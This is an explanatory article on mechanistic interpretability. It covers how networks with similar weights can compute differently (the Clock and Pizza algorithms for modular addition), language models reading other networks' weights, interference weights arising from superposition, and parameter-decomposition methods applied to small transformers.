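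The choice of penalty can decide which of the two exact algorithms is penalised less. With ReLU units, and with biases left out of the penalty, the double-sided algorithm needs 32 hidden units and pudding needs 17, one of which computes the shared sum. If each unit's weights are scaled to minimise the penalty, the sum of squares is 64 for the double-sided algorithm and 72 for pudding, so weight decay favours the double-sided one. The sum of absolute values is 64 for the double-sided algorithm and about 53 for pudding, so L1 favours pudding. Someone who trained with only one penalty could easily mistake the algorithm it favours for the natural way to do the task.

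Liao and colleagues also trained a network of the same size in the usual way, with the Adam optimiser. It had a lower loss than the hypernetwork's networks, but its graph was tangled. They suspect that it works roughly like the pudding algorithm, with several units per input and random signs, but they did not test this. The clean networks show what an understandable solution can look like, but the more accurate network may not use any of their solutions.

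### The same incoming weights, different jobs

A picture of incoming weights shows what activates a unit but not what the rest of the network does with the activation. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to work out the curvature of a surface from the shading in an image. Its hidden units developed receptive fields with light and dark regions, like those of the visual cortex cells usually called edge or bar detectors, although nobody had trained the network to find edges or bars. To tell what a unit did, Lehky and Sejnowski also needed its outgoing connections, which they called its projective field.

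Three networks can each have a hidden unit that computes relu(left − right), where left and right are the brightness on either side of a point. The picture of the unit's incoming weights is identical in all three, but its role depends on its outgoing weights. If its only strong outgoing weight leads to an output for "edge", the unit helps to find edges. If that weight leads to an output for "the surface faces left", the unit helps to estimate shape. If all its outgoing weights are zero, the unit has no effect on the output.

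Wen and colleagues proved a far more general result of this kind. They start with a large transformer with random weights, somewhat wider than a target transformer and with four times as many layers. With high probability, setting some of its weights to zero can make it closely approximate the target. Some of its layers then only pass their input along, and these layers can be anywhere in the stack. So one can pick any weight matrix in the large transformer, make its layer one that only passes its input along, and prune the other layers to approximate either of two different targets. The chosen matrix is then identical in two transformers that compute different functions.

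The theorem proves only that such pairs exist, and ordinary training may never produce one. Still, it means that no method can identify a transformer's function with certainty from one matrix. Wen and colleagues note that their results don't contradict research that traces a complete circuit through a particular model.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks with similar-looking weights can add numbers in different ways. On a clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way on a clock with 59 numbers. Each network has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each number, and in many of the networks the 59 embeddings form a circle when drawn in the right plane. A circle suggests that the network adds numbers by adding their angles. Some networks do, but others with equally good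 circles use a different method.

The algorithm that adds angles is the Clock. If a is at angle A on the circle and b is at angle B, then:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The network therefore has to multiply numbers that come from the two inputs. Attention can do this because it multiplies the values from one token by proportions that depend on other tokens.

The Pizza avoids this multiplication by taking the midpoint of the two embeddings. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints are all on the line from 2 to 8. The network only has to identify this line, which it can do using absolute values, since they are the same for both ends and easy to build from ReLU units.

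The weakness of the Pizza is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, have different sums but the same midpoint. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer c differ by a factor that reflects this:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

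Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of a circle with radius 1. On an ordinary clock face, the factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 12 and 4, and 0 for 1 and 7.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was always uniform. Both solved the task and had almost perfect circles. In the uniform network, the score of the right answer depended mostly on the difference between the two inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts, while in the standard network it hardly did. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each embedding. If a network averages two inputs, changing either has the same effect, whereas the effect of changing one factor in a product depends on the other factor. The average similarity between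 the two effects was 99% in the uniform network and 33% in the standard one.

Each network had several circles, with the numbers in a different order around each, and they then edited the weights so that only one circle remained. The uniform network's accuracy fell to about 33%, and it failed at particular differences between the inputs, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. After the edit, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the uniform network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. These tests all involve running the networks, and together they are strong evidence that the two work differently.

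The algorithm a network learns depends on its design. As Zhong and colleagues moved gradually from uniform to ordinary attention, the learned algorithm switched fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers had circles. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

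Even a clear circle may be almost useless to the network. The uniform network had six circles, and the main three were enough for 99.7% accuracy. The other three could compensate for the weakness of the Pizza, but on their own they reached only 16.7% accuracy. They remained visible in the embeddings, but Zhong and colleagues suspect that they helped early in training and that weight decay later removed most of their influence on the answer.

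Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same, more abstract procedure. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, a group of units favours answers spaced about four apart. Other groups have other spacings, and only the right answer gets strong support from all of them. The paper finds the same arrangement in a Clock network. This is compatible with the earlier result, because two networks can carry out the same abstract procedure and still make different mistakes when someone removes a part.

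### How weight decay brings out the circles

The circles depend on a penalty. Nanda, Chan and colleagues discovered the Clock in networks that grokked, meaning that they first memorised their training examples and only much later learned to answer new ones (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). With less weight decay, the networks took far longer to grok, and with no weight decay or other regulariser they did not grok.

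*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes three stages. The network memorises the training sums, then weight decay removes leftover noise and reduces the learned features to a few regular waves. A circle is two such waves, a cosine for one coordinate and a sine for the other. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay's effect as a threshold that determines whether the wave structure forms.

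Before grokking, the network gives wrong answers to new sums, and afterwards it gives right ones, so training has changed the function and not only chosen among equivalent sets of weights. The structure that weight decay brings out also solves the task, which is a better reason to take it seriously than its neat appearance.

But weight decay does not make the circles visible in the raw weights, because the penalty is the same for every rotation of the embeddings. Each position in the vector may mix waves from several circles, so a plot of the raw embedding table could look like noise. To see a circle, Zhong and colleagues first had to find the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Without that step, someone could easily conclude that the network had learned nothing regular.

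### Weights as text

If one function can have so many sets of weights, a reader who has only the weights must do more than recognize familiar patterns. In late 2026, several groups tested whether language models could read weights. Most of the tests followed a 2 November blog post by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had worked out from a network's weights that the network played the video game Pong.

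*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* confirms that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 can name the game that a small network plays. Each was right in all 12 attempts, and both fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. However, the networks receive the game as a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt specified which inputs represented the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Reordering the neurons doesn't hide this layout in the first layer, because each weight still belongs to a known position and kind of object. A person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap of the weights.

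The researchers then trained networks on three games they chose themselves. In one, moles pop up from nine holes and the player hits them by standing still on the right square. In each of three attempts, Astra found all nine holes and identified the game as Whac-A-Mole. But it wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it and should avoid the hitting action. In another game, it never identified a spaceship as the source of the objects the player must dodge. The first layer shows where things are on the board, but what the actions do depends on later layers.

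Astra did much better with a network it had written itself. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in its network for the game Breakout are nonzero. Astra and Opus 5.5 each turned the network back into a short program by analysing its weights in Python, without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. Opus 5.5 had also written a Breakout network, which follows a similar plan with different wiring. The units that choose the move have weights of 3 or −3 in Opus 5.5's network and of 200 to 1,000 in Astra's. Such networks are easy to read because they began as programs, whereas trained networks of the same size use nearly all their weights.

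*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) can reorder and rotate a network's hidden dimensions. These symmetries scramble the weights but preserve the function, so memorised positions become useless. On ten reading tasks, where the models could do calculations on the weights but not run the network, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1, Opus 5.5 scored 0.74 and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0.47. Comparing a reader's answers on the original and scrambled copies of the same network would directly test whether it relies on layout.

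Combining many steps seems to be harder than reading any one matrix. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to predict the outputs of tiny transformers from their weights. When the model had to work through an MLP layer at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%, the same as if it had used only the layer's input and ignored the weights. When it instead did one matrix multiplication at a time, with ordinary code handling the steps in between, its accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%.

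In Ahmed's test, Claude Opus 5.5 had no such help with the roughly 125,000 weights of each image classifier, but it still worked out some details of the training and the data. Certain layers keep a running variance that starts at 1 and retains 90% of its old value at each training step. From values near 0.73, which is 0.9³, Claude correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three steps. For networks trained on handwritten Japanese characters, it noticed that the weights for red, green and blue had stayed close together and inferred that the images were probably grey, but it wrongly identified the dataset as MNIST.

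Claude said it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones. For a network that tells cats from dogs, it looked at 10 of the 78 units in the last hidden layer and found that the evidence for the classes was strongest in the top row of the image and weakened towards the bottom. It took this as a sign of heads and ears. When Ahmed checked all 78 units, the evidence was strongest in the second row and did not weaken steadily towards the bottom.

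The classes can't be named from the last layer alone, because its outputs can be in any order. In one session on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Claude recognised this itself: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." It named the classes correctly by assuming the standard order, the same assumption that misled it when Ahmed moved the vehicles. To tell the cat output from the dog output without that assumption, it would have had to follow the weights back to the pixels. Ahmed did not test directly whether it could do this by asking it to calculate an output for a particular image. He also ran most versions of the experiment only once.

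## Interference: large weights that do not help the network

Some of the largest connections in a network serve no purpose, so they would make no sense even to a reader who could trace every weight from inputs to outputs without a mistake. They arise when a network has more features than dimensions to store them in. The network then stores the features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, and each overlap links two features even if they are unrelated.

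### Three features in two dimensions

Take a network that must squeeze three features into a vector of two numbers and recover them on the other side. The features are "French text", "computer code" and "recipe", and each is 1 when present and 0 otherwise. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so the network spreads the three features evenly, 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)

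code = (−0.5, 0.87)

recipe = (−0.5, −0.87)

These vectors are the columns of the first weight matrix, W. The second layer reads the features back with the same numbers, arranged as rows (Wᵀ). As with the expanded weights in InceptionV1, multiplying the two matrices gives the virtual weights from each feature to each output:

| | French output | Code output | Recipe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
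| Code | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The weight from French to code, for example, is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5.

The task needs only the 1s. Suppose that no training text is both French and code. The −0.5 comes only from the lack of space, although someone reading the table would think that the network had learned to treat French as evidence against code. The weight also has no effect, because the outputs pass through ReLU and the code output on a French text is 0 with or without it.

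The overlap does harm when a text is a French recipe, because the French and recipe outputs each get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the right value. If French recipes are rare, this does less harm than dropping one of the three features. With five features in the plane, neighbouring directions overlap by +0.31, so each feature also slightly activates its neighbours' outputs unless a negative bias prevents this.

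### A toy model with known answers

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the same kind of network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature present 2% of the time. The network only has to reproduce its input, so the researchers knew which virtual weights it needed. They describe the work as preliminary and have low confidence in all its claims.

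They give two definitions of interference. One compares a virtual weight with the ideal weight that the network is trying to approximate:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

The other looks at what happens to the loss when the weight is removed:

ΔL = loss without the weight − loss with the weight

The weight is real if ΔL is clearly positive, and interference if ΔL is zero or negative. The two definitions can give different results. For example, if the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, then −0.2 is interference under the first definition, but the whole weight is real under the second because the network does worse without it. The second definition is easier to apply to a language model because nobody knows the model's ideal weights.

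Retraining the network from a different random start also helped to separate the real weights from the interference weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

In language models, interference weights and real weights overlap in size, so a reader cannot separate them by ignoring small weights. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a harder task, in which 128 features share 16 dimensions and affect one another through a sparse random set of connections. Measuring ΔL for every weight would distinguish the two kinds, but a model with ten million features has 100 trillion feature pairs to measure. The researchers tried substitutes that take less computation, such as a weight's size, its average effect, and how often it has any effect. These looked much more promising when judged by how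 much of the total benefit they captured than by how many real weights they found.

Interference weights change what a network does. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that fool the network. Olah and colleagues think people who study a model's alignment can probably ignore these weights, but say this needs serious scrutiny.

### 331 million virtual weights

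*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) found interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text, about 98 million tokens of English and code. The model has a residual stream of 256 numbers, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the interference.

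Single MLP units often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced them with 4,096 features from a transcoder. This is a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few features at a time. They then multiplied the matrices along every route through the model. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, 5,120 in all, and the model has four attention heads:

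| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scores for the next token, directly | 21.0 million |
| Inputs | Scores for the next token, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Inputs | Features, directly | 21.0 million |
| Inputs | Features, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Features | Scores for the next token | 16.8 million |
| Inputs | Inputs (how much one attends to another) | 104.9 million |

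The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. As in the example with three features, most of these weights can't be set independently. The direct weights from tokens to tokens form a 4,096 × 4,096 table, but they all pass through the 256 numbers of the residual stream.

The word ACETYLCHOLINE, from the title of a scientific paper, shows how interference affects a prediction. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", though none of its three main routes ranks "E" first. The direct route scores " Mrs" highest, the attention route scores "ely" highest, and the MLP route scores "ATION" highest. "E" has the highest total because all three routes score it fairly high. For example, scores of 3, 3 and 3 add up to more than scores of 5, −1 and −2.

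The largest direct weight from "IN" is to the token "utions". "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two things about a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

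Here a lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and Varₚ(a) is the variance of those additions when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability p. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of a single token j, it becomes:

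effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Suppose the source is an input token that is always present, so its activation s is always 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 then has an effectiveness of 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.125. A large weight therefore has little effect if the model always gives its target token a very low probability.

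Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, the same quantity as ΔL in the toy model. For a weight to a single token's score, the rise at one place in the text is:

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, if j is the right next token

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))), if it is not

With w = 1, s = 1 and pⱼ = 0.5, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 when j is right and lowers it by 0.38 when j is wrong. The weight therefore helps on average if j is right more than 38% of the time. A positive weight to a token that is never right, like the one from "IN" to "utions", can only raise the loss.

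That weight is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. The other top tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters.

Some large weights do help the network. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the scores of the East Asian full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights lower the scores of " European" and " fran". Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

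Sorting by effectiveness does not always remove the interference either. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting moves these weights down the list, but some of the most harmful weights stay mixed in with the helpful ones.

A third feature responds to line breaks in blocks of program code. Judging by its most effective weights, attention detects that the surrounding text is code, and negative weights from other kinds of white space keep the feature off unless the token is a line break. The feature's largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but it depends little on position because the direct input from positions and the input through attention nearly cancel, leaving an almost constant sum.

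In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six groups, the most effective ones were all helpful. Within each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness, so no cut-off separates them.

### What is left after pruning

The researchers then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

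| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1% less probability, so most of the virtual weights are nearly useless. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage. But keeping only the most effective 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

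Turner and colleagues wanted a model sparse enough to read, but this one has too many helpful weights for that. They estimated helpfulness for 7,765 randomly chosen weights and found that 47.6% had a positive average, which would be about 158 million weights if the same share held for all the virtual weights. Some of those averages are positive only by chance, since a weight with no real effect is as likely to average slightly above zero as slightly below. But weights whose helpfulness was positive and statistically distinguishable from zero still made up tens of percent of the sample.

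The count is smaller if small benefits are ignored. In the sample, 2.43% of the weights provided 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% provided 99%. The same percentages of the whole model would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. These figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many together may have a different effect.

The researchers doubt that a better way of ranking weights would be enough, because so many weights help a little. They suspect that the model needs different units, or a better basis. Suppose that each of 1,000 French tokens makes each of the same 1,000 French tokens more likely to come next. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million weights, all of them helpful, while connecting them through a single unit for "French" takes 2,000. Pruning the million weights would never produce the smaller description. A good basis would be recognisable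 because nearly all of its weights could be removed.

### Splitting weights into learned parts

Training with few connections avoids much of the interference from the start, but it doesn't explain models that already exist. Parameter decomposition takes a trained network and learns how to split its weights into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements for the parts:

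- Together they add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

In the example with three features, W splits into one part for each column:

W = French column + code column + recipe column

Each part has zeros in the other two columns. On a French text, the network does not need the code and recipe parts, and removing them also removes the virtual weights of −0.5. A standard factorisation of W, such as singular value decomposition, would give at most two parts, because W has only two rows.

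The 2025 method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters for an input. It keeps the top few parts and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the right directions for five features in two dimensions and for 40 features in ten, but the parts were about 10% and 6% too small, respectively. It also found a part for each of 100 simple functions in a network that computes them with 50 hidden units, none of which belongs to a single function. But every part takes as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher has to guess in advance how many parts an input needs.

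*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller parts. Each part belongs to a single weight matrix and has rank one, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For every input, a small learned function gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with g = 1 stays unchanged, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training requires the output to stay the same under this random scaling and penalises high values of g, so a part gets a high g only if weakening it would change the output.

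The new method recovered the same features with almost no shrinkage. In the network with 50 hidden units, APD had split the output weights into about 100 parts, one for each function, but the new method found a single block that the network uses as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's split to a badly chosen setting.

The requirement that parts add up may not suit every network. Olah and colleagues describe a network that must double two features stored in opposite directions of one dimension, as +1 and −1. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own part with a weight of 2, the parts would add up to 4. One can call the shared weight a single part, but this seems less natural when features only partly share a weight.

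### From toy models to language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. When they suppressed one part that was active on "Woods", the model became much less likely to answer "golf". For Bryant, they had to suppress two parts, one for the first name and one for the surname. The model's answers about unrelated facts hardly changed, and it still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the model stores these facts, but they cite evidence that editing one place in a model can change a fact even if the model does not store it there.

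In 2026, Braun and colleagues produced the first decomposition of a whole language model, adding the search for damaging removals used to test faithfulness. They split 24 weight matrices of their four-layer model, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each token. Allowing the method more parts did not increase the number in use, whereas larger transcoders kept dividing features into narrower ones.

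The parts describe the model only approximately. With all of them, the loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the parts that the method marks as important for each token, it is 2.94, a loss the original model reached about 12% of the way through training. The description also fails when the search for damaging removals runs longer. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps.

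Some parts cover behaviour spread over several attention heads. In the second layer, one query part and one key part together direct attention to recent tokens in most of the heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention, while removing other query parts made little difference.

The researchers also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 0.586. Six parts were enough to raise the probability to 0.895. They form two readable paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other predicting a pronoun after "lost". But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to restore some of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A larger circuit of 150 parts, chosen to withstand such a search, still gave 0.443. The diagram that is easiest to read is therefore badly incomplete, because the six parts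 leave out whatever normally suppresses other answers.

Braun and colleagues edited the model by hand by changing one part, which responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed the direction this part writes so that the model would follow with "o", making a surprised face, and the edit worked. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers had chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts used only for them.

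Using learned parts does not eliminate interference. The parts still affect one another through the residual stream, so Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in the virtual weights between them. The 2026 decomposition shows something similar. One query part responds strongly to most forms of "to be", but usually affects the output only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". After "she" or "they", the part responds the same way, but there is no matching key, and the model usually doesn't need it.
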